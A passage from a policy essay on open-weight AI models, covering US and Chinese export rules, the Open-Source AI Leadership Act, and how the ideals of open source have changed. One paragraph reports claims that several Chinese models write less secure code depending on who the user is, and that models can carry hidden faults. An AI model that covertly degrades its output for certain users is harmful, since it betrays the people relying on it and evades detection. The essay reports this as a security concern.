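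The draft also resembles the American encryption rules that Bernstein fought in the 1990s. Both treat publishing something online as an export that may need official permission, and both give officials a lot of discretion. The draft, for example, doesn't name the rankings that count. Bernstein won court rulings against his government, which a Chinese developer would probably find harder to do.

| Measure | Latest known status |
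|---|---|
| US testing framework | Voluntary, and reportedly exempts open models |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 |
| Removal of DeepSeek from US civilian agencies | Ordered in October |
| Disclosure of Chinese models by US companies | Under discussion in November |
| The House chairmen's 12 recommendations | None enacted when they appeared |
| Chinese export licences for leading models | Still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) |

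### What is left of the ideology

The idea that people have a right to information has almost disappeared from this debate. The letter's signatories appealed to prices, competition and American leadership, and the Action Plan appealed to global standards. Liang's remark about culture comes closest to the older view. The claim that openness produces better technology has fared best, because officials in both countries can use it without giving up any power.

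The distrust of the state survives in part. In their letter, Nvidia and its co-signers wanted the government to leave open models alone, but also to help pay for computing power and data. May and Barlow probably would have seen a contradiction in this, though Stallman, who once proposed a tax to pay programmers, would not have. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, goes further than the letter. Leading laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, and the institute would grant it only to those that regularly publish capable open-weight models, on a set schedule and after independent risk tests.

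The claim about power has changed most. Hughes and Stallman wanted individuals to control their own machines. The letter's signatories write of "institutional sovereignty" and "American sovereignty", meaning that companies and a country should not depend on outsiders. Individuals may also benefit, but mostly as a side effect.

Sympathisers can reply that motives matter little, because a downloaded model works the same whatever the reasons for publishing it. Government money also supported openness from the start, since the Department of Defense funded the MIT lab where Stallman learned to share code. If rivalry leads two states to pay for models that volunteers could never afford, everyone else benefits. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if the United States doesn't develop safer open models, it will leave the field to Chinese ones.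 *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) asks whether the real contest is now between open and closed models, which would put Meta and DeepSeek partly on the same side.

One criticism is that favouring a country's own models contradicts the principle of openness. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act counts a model as a "qualified open model" only if Americans developed it. Stallman's four freedoms don't depend on the developer's nationality, and by his standard DeepSeek's MIT-licensed weights are freer than Meta's Muse Spark Open, whose licence limits commercial hosting.

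Security officials say a model's origin matters because a model can carry its maker's censorship or hidden faults. Samm Sacks, a China specialist quoted in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, thinks the important question is who owns and operates the server. She is right about data, since a model on an American server need not send anything to China, but a fault in the weights remains wherever the model runs. The Manhattan Institute says independent tests found that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is, and most companies have no good way to look for such faults.

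The more serious criticism is that national advantage is a temporary reason to publish. Bostrom, who had a laboratory in mind, warned that a reversible policy of openness isn't a credible commitment. A government has even more ways to reverse itself. China's draft rules apply to models large or good enough to be worth withholding, much as Meta withheld Muse Wonder. Colville calls the rules a blow to the principles of open-source research because they put officials in charge of a community that had relied on peer review and free publication.

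Neither government can take back the copies of K3 that people already have, so Hughes was right that widely dispersed software is very hard to shut down. He was thinking of programs that volunteers could maintain and improve, but K3's users will need Moonshot or another large laboratory to publish its successor. The Chinese government is preparing to decide whether to let Moonshot publish it.
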